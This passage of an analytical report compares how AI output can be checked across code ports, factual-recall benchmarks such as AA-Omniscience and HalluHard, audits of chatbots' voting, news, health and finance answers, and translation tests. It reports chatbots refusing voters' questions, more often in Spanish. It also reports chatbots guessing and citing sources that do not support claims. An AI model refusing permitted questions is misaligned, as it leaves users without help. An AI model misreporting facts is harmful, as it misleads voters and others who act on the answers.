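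All four faults concern hostile or absurd behaviour by the other program, whereas the conformance tests check whether two programs that follow the standard can communicate. Thousands more tests of the same kind would probably have missed them too.

The specification also left some behaviour undefined, such as how to treat an unknown value in one kind of field when that field is one of several alternatives. McGinniss followed the Java version of Protocol Buffers. The Go version doesn't support the rule for such fields, yet it passes the conformance suite, which doesn't test them. In another case, the C++ version ignores extra bits at the end of a very long number, while buffa rejects the number. Claude was good at finding these gaps, but only when McGinniss told it to compare the specification, the tests and the code with established versions.

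Differential testing would also reveal such disagreements, but it could not settle them, because none of the existing versions is the standard for correct behavior, as the old program is in a port. Buf, which makes tools for Protocol Buffers, later reported that connect-rust was already in production at Anthropic, although its interface might still change before version 1.0.

### How long the old program can serve as a check

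The tests for the Messages API port proved too weak, but the port also supports the view that ports are unusually easy to check. Anthropic had a stronger check available because the old program could process any request and show the right result. Fuzzing extends this check to inputs that no user has sent yet. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fuzzing for Porting Programs* (2025) argues that language models could make way for ports and other sweeping changes that a senior engineer would once have resisted until every other option had failed.

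Comparing a port with the old program takes work. The comparison must not repeat actions that affect the outside world, such as charging a customer or sending an email. The old program may also change during the port. Anthropic's did, so the team added an automatic check that made anyone who changed the Python version deal with the Rust version as well.

Rare cases need a long comparison. If one request in a million is of a certain kind, a comparison of a million requests has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a comparison of five million has a 99.3% chance. Heavy traffic does not help find faults that depend on the date. A fault that appears only on 31 December would not show up between April and September, although engineers could look for it by setting both programs' clocks forward. Once a team has permanently switched off the old program, it can no longer check a new doubt by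 comparing the two.

LiteLLM, which gives programmers a single interface to models from many companies, plans its move from Python to Rust around these limits. It starts with one provider and its simplest service, which reads text from images. The Rust version has to match the Python output byte for byte in production before LiteLLM extends it to other providers. Services that stream their replies come next, and the most complex service comes last. The least-used providers, which would also supply the fewest requests to compare, will stay on Python for now.

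## Controlled tests of factual answers

A factual answer has no earlier version to check it against, as a ported program does, so researchers who test factual answers write the questions in advance and store the right answer to each one. On one such test, two Google models now answer fewer than one question in twenty wrongly, largely because they decline to answer many questions. Results are much worse when models write longer answers and have to cite sources.

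### The AA-Omniscience benchmark

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures what models can recall and how often they guess. It has 3,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

For the first version of *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), an agent took facts from authoritative publications and turned them into questions that only an expert in the field should be able to answer. The researchers tried the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. The agent also rewrote or removed ambiguous questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several right answers, so the final wording specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

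The questions are closed-book, so the model must answer from memory, without search or documents. It is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model compares each reply with the stored answer. One question is about the energy content of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place, and the stored answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partly right, "28.0" counts as wrong, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention.

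Let *c* be the number of right answers, *p* the number that are partly right, *i* the number that are wrong and *a* the number of abstentions. The benchmark has three measures:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions the model got right. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 20%, because it gave wrong answers to 10 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. If a later version also answers 30 of those 40 correctly, it still gives 10 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50%.

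The net score takes away a point for each wrong answer, since a score that counts only right answers rewards guessing.

### Two ways to score 46

Any two of the three measures determine the third. If *A* is the accuracy and *h* the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the share of wrong answers is *h*(1 − *A*). The net score *N*, also as a fraction, is therefore *A* − *h*(1 − *A*), which gives

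*A* = (*N* + *h*) / (1 + *h*).

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Its accuracy should therefore be 0.65/1.11, or about 59%, with about 5% of answers wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports 58%, and rounding accounts for the difference. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a published accuracy of 68% and net score of 46, so 22% of its answers were wrong.

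The table compares four leading models as of the start of November 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Some figures come from this arithmetic, and some rows don't add up to exactly 100%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
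| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score, but Fable 5.1 answered far more questions correctly and also attempted most of the ones it didn't get right. Leaving aside partly right answers, about 24% of its answers were wrong, compared with about 4% of Argon's. A person who can easily check an answer might prefer Fable 5.1, because it correctly answers 20 more questions in every hundred. Argon is the safer choice for someone who will act on the answer without checking it.

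The ranking also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Deducting one point suits cases where a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. With a three-point penalty, the scores would be about 45 for Carbon, 42 for Argon, 13 for Opus 5.5 and 2 for Fable 5.1. A nine-point penalty makes answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence, by the formula in Kalai and colleagues' work. Under that penalty, Argon would lead with about 29 and Fable 5.1 would score −130. These calculations use the models' answers under the existing instructions. Models told about a larger penalty might have abstained more often.

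### What changed in a year

When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score of 36 models, at 4.8. Jackson and colleagues found that only two others scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26%, but answered only 16% of the questions correctly.

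A year later, the best net score was 54 and the lowest hallucination rate was 4%. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the questions had changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has half as many questions as the original. The firm removed questions that no longer separated the models because most could answer them. It also added new questions, corrected faulty ones and dropped the 600 it had published in 2025, which developers could have used in training.

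Most models score lower on the new version than on the old one, so the change of questions probably makes the progress look smaller than it was. The change of grader made it look larger, but Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that scores on the updated tests rose only slightly when a newer OpenAI model took over the grading in August 2026. That increase is far too small to explain a rise of nearly 50 points.

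Hallucination rates improved unevenly. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus guessed on 48% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and in 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on 50%. But accuracy rose from 36% to 65% between the two models, and the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from about 31% to 17%. Most of this improvement came from greater knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also had a hallucination rate of 50%. Google's models abstained much more, although Carbon's hallucination rate was higher than Argon's. Out of every hundred questions, Carbon answered ten more correctly than Argon and two or three more incorrectly.

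### Longer answers and their citations

Web search makes short questions much easier. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. About 3% of SimpleQA's entries are thought to contain errors, so this is close to the highest possible score.

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to be harder. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model writes follow-up questions, so that each conversation has three turns. The models being tested must cite a source for each factual claim. Half of the research-paper questions come from papers cited only 5 to 30 times, which are unlikely to appear often in training text.

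A separate model checks a sample of the claims. It searches the web and opens the full text of the cited source, including PDF files, to determine whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited a real paper on SimpleQA for the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time.

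Programming answers seldom have citations, so there the checker looks for packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist. A single one makes the whole answer a hallucination. The table gives the hallucination rates of the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
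|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines. It made little difference to GPT-5.2's answers about legal cases, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse at programming with search than without it. These models date from before February 2026, and newer ones may well do better. A true statement still counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, so the percentages don't mean that 30% to 60% of the claims were false.

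Search was much better at preventing invented sources than at preventing unsupported claims. Without search, 38.6% of Opus 4.5's claims about research papers had a faulty reference, and with search only 7.0% did. But even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of its claims. With search, 6.4% of GPT-5.2's claims had a faulty reference and 51.6% were not supported by the cited source. Fan and colleagues think claims went unsupported partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. The models could find a paper's title and a short extract, but not the details in the full text.

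A reader who checks only that a reference exists would therefore miss most of these faults. Based on the figures for research papers with search, such a reader would accept about 76% of Opus 4.5's hallucinated claims and 88% of GPT-5.2's. Both rates are higher than that of the verifier in the retry calculation with a false-accept rate of 0.5.

Tests of longer professional work handle this problem differently. In AA-Briefcase, another benchmark from Artificial Analysis, agents write memos, spreadsheets and presentations using thousands of supplied files. Under the grading instructions that Artificial Analysis publishes, the grading model judges citations by whether they are present, specific and well formed, because it is not given the external sources. It also checks each document against a list of requirements, so a mistake on any of these still loses marks, but a citation that looks right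 could pass even if its source does not support the claim. The current version of Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, is stricter. Artificial Analysis reports that graders check every document against the task's source files, and that one material hallucination reduces the score to zero even if the work meets every other requirement.

Two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to check for Fan and colleagues whether sources supported just over 120 claims, or about five minutes per claim, because they had to understand the papers first. The automatic checker is faster, but it agreed with the students' joint verdict on only 87.9% of these decisions, while the students agreed with each other on 92.5%. Small differences between models on HalluHard therefore mean little, though the checker's mistakes are unlikely to explain why search halved Opus 4.5's average rate.

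Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again later in the conversation. In the three subjects that required citations, the hallucination rate generally rose with each turn. In programming it fell, because follow-up questions tended to narrow from building something to fixing one function.

More reasoning didn't reliably help. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, rose to 33.5% at the medium setting, and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more references, which gave them more chances to make a mistake.

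### Why leaderboards disagree

The same model can look very reliable on one test and very unreliable on another. GPT-5 illustrates this, although the exact settings varied between tests:

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Long answers about well-documented topics, without search | About 1% hallucinations |
| SimpleQA | Short questions, with search | 95.1% right |
| HalluHard | Three-turn conversations with citations, without search | 64.8% hallucinations on average |
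| AA-Omniscience, 2025 | Difficult short questions, from memory | 39% right, about 49% wrong |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of questions. LongFact covers topics that are extensively documented online, while AA-Omniscience selects for questions that leading models found hard. Neither figure estimates how often GPT-5 would mislead an ordinary user.

The tests also require different skills. A model that summarises a supplied document must stay within the text, while one that answers from memory must have learned the fact and be able to retrieve it. Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) scores memory, search and the use of supplied documents separately for this reason. Recalling a fact also differs from recognising it, so *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests knowledge with both multiple-choice questions and questions that the model must answer in its own words. In HalluHard,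 GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 without search and worse with it, so a ranking based on only one of these conditions would have put the wrong model first for some users.

A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it admits ignorance. Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, had a better net score than some newer models that did better on most other tests. Fan and colleagues studied abstention with 350 short questions. Some were about real but little-known artworks and research papers, and others used the same wording for works the researchers had invented. Models often declined to answer about the invented works but tended to guess about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually seen some trace of a real work, which gives a guess a small chance of being right. If so, a test that used only invented works would make models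 look better at recognising the limits of their knowledge than they are.

Search and memory also affect each other. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the benchmark's launch announcement, gives the example of a question about MCP, which in AI usually stands for Model Context Protocol. A model that wrongly expands the abbreviation to "Multi Client Persistence" will search for that phrase and find pages that don't answer the question.

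Companies' own figures add to the confusion. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI changed this to 2% later that day and lowered the previous model's figure from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the edits as fixes to make the numbers reflect the available model as closely as possible. Astra's rate on AA-Omniscience was 50%. This figure and OpenAI's could both be accurate, because AA-Omniscience uses unusually hard questions and leaves right answers out of the calculation. A hallucination rate means little unless the source also specifies the questions, the tools the model could use and what the number is a percentage of.

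### Questions with one known answer

Automatic grading needs questions with a fixed answer. The questions in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* must be unambiguous, have exactly one right answer and not depend on the date. The memory part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* includes questions about facts that change over time only if they specify the time, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" Wikipedia must also support every answer there.

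Even with these restrictions, a stored answer can be wrong, and a model that answers correctly is then marked wrong, just as correctly ported code can fail a faulty test. The original SimpleQA contained incorrect answers and had too many questions on certain topics, so *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) offers a cleaned set of 1,000 questions.

Factual benchmarks are therefore checkable tasks too, at least for the examiner. Wrong answers on AA-Omniscience show what happens when a model has to answer without checking, not that facts are impossible to check. One of the benchmark's programming questions is about the type of error JavaScript gives when a program tries to delete a property in a particular way. A model without tools has to remember the answer, but an agent could run a few lines of code to find out.

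The question "Can I still register to vote?" would not qualify for any of these benchmarks as it stands. A question writer could turn it into "What was the last day to register online in Michigan for the election of 3 November 2026?" That question has one answer, 19 October, but the writer has added the state and the method of registration, which the original leaves out. A chatbot could get the rewritten question right and still wrongly tell a Michigan resident on 26 October that it was too late to register at all.

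## Audits of chatbots answering the public's questions

Benchmark writers avoid questions whose answers depend on the date or on who is asking, but the public often asks such questions. Auditors put them to widely used chatbots and judge the replies, often against answers they compiled from official sources. In 2025 and 2026, audits covered voting, news, health and personal finance. They reported failure rates from 0% to 90%, largely because auditors counted different things as failures.

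### Ten weeks of the same questions

In Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity describes ten weeks of asking leading models the same questions every day. Its staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. These ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The charity used five criteria:

- Factuality: the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
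- Transparency: the chatbot admits uncertainty, cites good sources and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness: the answer is current, or the chatbot warns that its information may be old.
- Consistency: the answer stays materially the same over time and when the wording of the question changes.
- Civic responsibility: the answer is balanced and does not spread misinformation.

Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented old figures or policies as current. Several gave a single answer to questions on which England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules, so one nation's rule appeared to apply to all four. The chatbots also varied in whether they named their sources. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

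Asking a chatbot the same question every day can reveal faults that a single test would probably miss. If the chatbot gets the question wrong on one day in ten, an auditor who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the error, while one who asks daily for 70 days is almost certain to see it at least once.

The good result on misinformation may not extend to newer rumours. In a separate analysis in August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after the charity published articles about the claims.

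### A question about an Arizona ballot

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit research organisation, tested six chatbots on election questions in June 2026 (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions and five leading ones based on false or disputed claims. They asked each chatbot every question once in English and once in Spanish, which gave 2,400 responses. They used the models each company offers for free, with web search switched on.

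One question from Arizona was about mail ballots. If officials cannot match the signature on a ballot envelope to the voter, the voter has until five calendar days after Election Day in 2026 to fix the problem, which election officials call curing the signature. The researchers first wrote a full answer from official sources.

Every model except Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a deadline of five business days for fixing a signature. That had been the rule for elections that included a federal office, but a state law temporarily replaced it for elections from 2024 to 2026. The election was on Tuesday 3 November, so the deadline was Sunday 8 November, not Tuesday 10 November as under the old rule. A voter who relied on the old rule and went to fix the signature on Monday would have been a day late.

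Of the 12 responses to this question, seven were outdated or inaccurate. No model did well in Arizona overall. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, answered only 70% of the state's questions accurately and completely. De la Fuente and her co-authors suspect that current information was hard for all the models to find. In Ohio, by contrast, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests differences between the models.

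### What the election audits found

For the ordinary questions, a language model first compared each answer with the prepared one and flagged possible mistakes. Seven analysts then graded the answers. In English, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. GPT-5.5 scored 89% and Gemini 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. DeepSeek's model relied on past elections in 20% of its English answers. In Spanish, only 55% of all answers were accurate and complete.

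de la Fuente and colleagues conclude that 12% of the English answers, the outdated and inaccurate ones, could seriously mislead a voter. But their own grading rules define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a wasted trip. Some of the omissions they describe were minor and others were not, so the share of harmful answers probably lies somewhere between 12% and 29%.

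The models did much better on the leading questions. They refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of English responses and 89% of Spanish ones, and supported it in only 1% and 2%. They were weakest on vaguer concerns, such as claims about people collecting other voters' ballots. The researchers think the models did better on specific stories about past fraud because journalists have thoroughly debunked them, which gives the models plenty of articles to draw on.

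A larger test ran closer to the election. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned it from Dewey Digital, which by late October had collected 151,872 answers from seven products on 63 close races. The questions were popular Google autocomplete suggestions, word for word, so they resemble real searches more closely than questions researchers write. Gardner, who founded the non-profit, reports that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

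Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three answers, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If every product supplied the same number of answers, the error rate for the other four must have averaged about 7%. In one example from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A deadline that is too late is more dangerous than one that is too early, because it gives the user no reason to hurry.

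When NPR asked the companies to respond, Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The non-profit replied that it had obtained comparable results through the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic's objection also applies to the ISD test, since the researchers reached five of the six models through developer interfaces. A test of the text alone would also miss the banner in Claude's app that directs voters to TurboVote, a non-partisan information service.

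States United had reported much better results earlier in the year. In September and October 2025, 6.9% of answers from Google's AI and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the rate was zero for both. However, the two rounds covered different states, and from about 2 February Google often replaced its written answers to election questions with a list of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists, which contain no statements an auditor could mark as wrong.

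Chatbots seem to have become more accurate since the previous presidential election. In a 2024 test, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated nearly half of Claude's answers inaccurate, and more than 60% of those from Gemini and two other models. The later audits used different questions and grading, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### News, health and personal finance

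The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated one of the largest audits of chatbots' answers about the news. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, with professional journalists taking part, assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) concluded that the products routinely misrepresent news in every language and country tested. In the foreword, BBC and EBU officials acknowledge improvements since an earlier BBC study but still call the level of errors alarmingly high.

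The broadcasters have a stake in this result. Chatbots draw on their journalism and compete for their audience, and the EBU is pressing technology companies to agree to standards for using news. The journalists' judgments may still be sound, and many of the errors are easy to confirm. DIGIT reports that in the earlier BBC study, ChatGPT said Rishi Sunak was still prime minister and Nicola Sturgeon was still Scotland's first minister after both had left office.

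Forum AI, which evaluates AI models, reported a far higher failure rate for news. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes how experts judged 12,542 answers from four chatbots. On questions about the midterm elections, 90% of the answers had a material flaw, but flaws included a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers had at least one factual error.

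Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports on a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in which a fifth of the answers were rated "highly problematic". The rating is based on how serious the problems were, so the figure is not a count of all answers that contained a mistake.

In the finance audit, which had the strictest grading, an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advice firms, put 121 questions to 18 models five times each. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports an average pass rate of 43% for the 17 models still in use. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the time overall but only a third of the time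 on the hardest questions, which combined several tax rules with exact figures.

An all-or-nothing rule produces low scores even when most of each answer is right. A chatbot that gets each of ten required items right 92% of the time will pass about 43% of the time. Code ports also score low under such a rule, as Vals AI's benchmark showed. Comparing Saturn's 57% failure rate with an average test score for ports therefore doesn't show that chatbots are worse at finance than agents are at code.

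Saturn sells to human advisers, so it benefits if the public distrusts general-purpose chatbots. Its strict rule is defensible for some questions, because a pension answer that leaves out a deadline can cost the reader money. But under the same rule, an answer also fails if it omits a warning the reader didn't need.

The table shows how much the definition of failure differs between audits:

| Source | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
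|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | A factual error about voting or candidates | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | An outdated or inaccurate answer about voting | 12% |
| Gardner, October | An outdated or inaccurate fact about voting logistics | 13.9% |
| Houston | A "highly problematic" medical answer | A fifth |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | An outdated, inaccurate or incomplete answer about voting | 29% |
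| Bloomberg Government | At least one factual error about elections | Nearly 36% |
| Randall | Any required item missing or wrong in a financial answer | 57% |
| Forum AI | A factual error, partisan lean or foreign state-controlled source | 90% |

### Why the answers failed

Kalai and colleagues' theorems explain why a model invents facts it never learned. The audits contain likely examples, such as Meta's model twice giving the date of Election Day as 4 November. But invention accounts for only a small part of the failures. In Saturn's test, made-up rules caused 6.1% of the failures, which is about 3.5% of all answers.

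The failures fall into six kinds, and a model with a better memory would avoid only some of them:

| Cause | Example | Would a better memory prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A tax rule that does not exist | Often |
| Stale information | Arizona's old signature deadline | Only until the next change |
| Missing place or personal detail | One UK nation's rules given for all four | No |
| Poor sources | Old news articles used for a current question | Only if the model trusts its memory over the source |
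| Omission | No mention of a deadline that applies | Seldom |
| Inconsistency | Wrong on one day, right on the next | Partly |

A language model cannot recall a change made after its training. Arizona moved its primary from August to July in early 2026, and in June Meta's model still gave the old date. Models can also get older changes wrong. In 2024 Minnesota relaxed its rule on who may witness an absentee ballot, yet two years later the models frequently cited the old requirement. Even a model that remembered everything published about Minnesota would have to work out which of the two rules was in force.

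A model also lacks any information about the user that nobody has given it. The consumer group Which? found a ChatGPT answer that said travellers to the mostly EU Schengen area must have travel insurance. This is true for people who need a visa, but UK residents don't need one for ordinary visits. The answer could have included that condition or a question about whether the user needed a visa.

Chatbots can handle missing details better when they cannot guess them. In the second round of the States United test, ChatGPT mentioned the state's election site in 88.2% of its answers about the nearest polling place, which depends on the voter's address. It did so in only 33.6% of its answers to other questions, many of which also depended on official information that changes.

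Omission was the most common failure where auditors measured it, accounting for more than half of the failures in both Saturn's test and the English part of ISD's. The model could evidently find some of the missing information. Utah asks mail voters to write a four-digit identification number on the ballot, but in 2026 officials still count a ballot without it if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about the number directly, 10 of 12 answers explained this. Nine answers to three broader questions about voting by mail mentioned the number, but only four of them explained that the signature was enough. A reader of the other five might have believed that forgetting the number would void the ballot.

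Omissions also explain about 64% of the gap between English and Spanish answers. When asked whether a person could vote by mail, the same models, covering the same states, gave complete and accurate answers 77% of the time in English and 42% of the time in Spanish. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones, so length does not explain the difference.

Citing official sources did not guarantee a good answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models in ISD's test, yet 95% of GPT-5.5's citations on the ordinary questions were to government sites, compared with 38% of Gemini's. Whether an answer cited any source mattered more. Only a third of the answers without a citation were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. The questions a model answers without searching may differ from the rest, but the correlation suggests that relying on memory alone made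 answers worse.

A model can also misread a good source. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* describes how Microsoft's chatbot read a journalist's court reports and accused the journalist of the crimes described in them. The reports already contained the information needed to avoid this error, though more knowledge of the case might also have prevented it.

Inconsistent answers have at least two possible causes. A model that has not learned a date reliably may give a different one each time, and better memory would help. But a chatbot that searches may find different pages on different days, or use the same page differently. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested models on questions about British public services and found that the quality of their answers varied greatly, with a long tail of poor ones. One good answer is therefore limited evidence that the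 next will be good.

### The limits of an audit

An audit's failure rate applies only to the questions in that audit. ISD chose its ten states partly because they had recently changed their election rules, were in court over them or had a history of disputes. The researchers warn against reading the results as a national average. Even a representative sample of states would not give the share of users who receive a wrong answer, because an audit usually counts every question equally and people ask some questions far more often than others. The autocomplete questions in Dewey Digital's test reduce this problem, but they cover only close races.

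Products also change faster than auditors publish. States United planned to compare an ordinary Google session with one from an account that had a history of reading sceptical articles about elections. But it collected all of that account's responses after Google had switched to links, so it could not separate the effect of the account from that of the new format. Court rulings can also change the official answers, so an answer that ISD marked as correct in June could have been wrong by November even if the model had not changed.

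Most of these tests consist of single questions. A real user can reply "I live in Michigan" or ask whether there are exceptions, and the second answer may correct the first or introduce new mistakes. ISD asked each question only once per model and language, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

Refusals complicate the comparison further, because a chatbot that refuses to answer makes no factual errors but leaves the voter to look elsewhere. In Dewey Digital's test, 32% of the responses to voting questions in Spanish were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

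Few of the audits compare chatbots with any alternative. The Decoder criticized the earlier BBC study for this, since it did not measure how often people make similar mistakes. A 12% rate of wrong or outdated voting answers would be alarming if local election offices made almost no mistakes on the same questions, but less so if a typical web search misled people just as often. Search is also becoming harder to use as a separate comparison, because 60% of Americans read AI-generated summaries of search results, according to a survey that ISD cites.

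One study, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), does have a search baseline. It compared people who learned about politics from a chatbot with people who searched the internet themselves, and found similar gains in knowledge. This is evidence against the view that chatbots leave the public worse informed than search does. But the study measured average knowledge, and a chatbot could match search on average while giving a few users a wrong deadline when the state's own page would have given them the right one.

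## Comparisons that separate the possible causes

A port and a voter's question differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to show which difference matters. Other tasks share only some of a port's four properties. A model translating a news article into Czech has the complete source text, as a porting agent does, but no test suite to check the Czech. A model proving a theorem has a strict check but no source text to work from.

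### Translation between human languages

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly translation contest judged by people. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. For 15 language pairs, annotators marked errors in the systems' translations and in human ones. The human translations reached the top group for only six of the 15 pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, beat the other models in 14 pairs. The organisers had sought out difficult texts, so a model that has the source text but no check on its output can do very well even on hard material. The leading systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, specialised terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender.

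Translation has automatic scores, but they are poor checks. Some count overlaps with a reference translation, and others come from models trained to predict human ratings. In 2025, the system Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first by automatic scores for all but one language pair, but the annotators ranked it considerably lower. *REBEAL* (2026), which draws on earlier WMT ratings, argues that human references are no longer the best translations and that automatic scores don't reflect this. An agent that retried until such a score was high could end up with a translation that readers like less.

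According to the contest's page, *EMNLP 2026* (2026), the organisers planned not to use automatic scores to eliminate weak systems in 2026, and to have people compare translations side by side. *In the Blind* (2026) reports 561,481 marked errors in 102,060 judged items across 48 systems, or about 5.5 errors per item, including minor ones. Human judgments are also noisy. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that on some tasks a model agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, though agreement was often low.

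*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples that most current systems fail on. One is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The word "men's" in the source shows that the nurses are men, but every leading model tested used *sestra*, the usual Czech word for a nurse, which is feminine. The contributor's own translation uses a masculine word for health workers.

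Each example comes with rules, such as the one against *sestra* in this example, and a second model checks the translation against them. Contributors could submit an example only if at least eight of ten systems broke a rule and the contributor's own translation broke none. They tried about ten inputs for every one that qualified, so the failure rates don't describe everyday translation. On a subset of 911 examples, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed between 37% and 44%, depending on which model did the checking.

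The researchers then gave the translating models the rules in advance. The source text stayed the same:

| What the models received | Translations that passed every rule | Average score from a general-purpose model judge |
|---|---|---|
| The source text | 7.2% | 68.5 |
| The source text and rules the models had written themselves | 12.9% | 69.5 |
| The source text and rules written by people | 89.8% | 86.0 |

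Part of the last result is unsurprising, because a rule often gives the answer away. One, for example, specifies that "babka" means a pastry in this text. Other rules, such as a requirement that the translation contain a creative pun, leave the model to find most of the solution. The models' own rules helped little because a model has to identify a difficulty before it can write a good rule for it. If it misses that the nurses are men, for example, it will not write a rule about their gender.

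The nurse sentence had no automatic check until somebody spent time making one. Once a person had written the rules, models could apply them fairly reliably. The rule-based rankings scored 90.5 for agreement with the human ranking, where 100 means identical rankings, and those of general-purpose judges scored 34.9. People rated only six systems and the contributors' translations, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

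### Long edits to a supplied document

A translation is usually a single step, whereas *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) studies work done over many steps, using real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting, crystallography and music notation. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, was developed at Microsoft and consists of edits that can be undone. In one task, a model splits an organisation's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges the files back in date order in a fresh session. A perfect model would end up with the original accounts.

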